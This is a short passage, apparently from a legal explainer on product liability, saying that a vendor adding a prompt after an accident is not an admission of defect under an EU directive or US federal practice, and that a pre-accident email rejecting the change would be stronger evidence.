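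A vendor that adds the prompt after the accident is not admitting that the old version was defective. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, and US federal courts generally do not let claimants use later improvements to prove negligence or a defect. A pre-accident email in which a manager rejected an engineer's proposal to add the prompt would be much stronger evidence.
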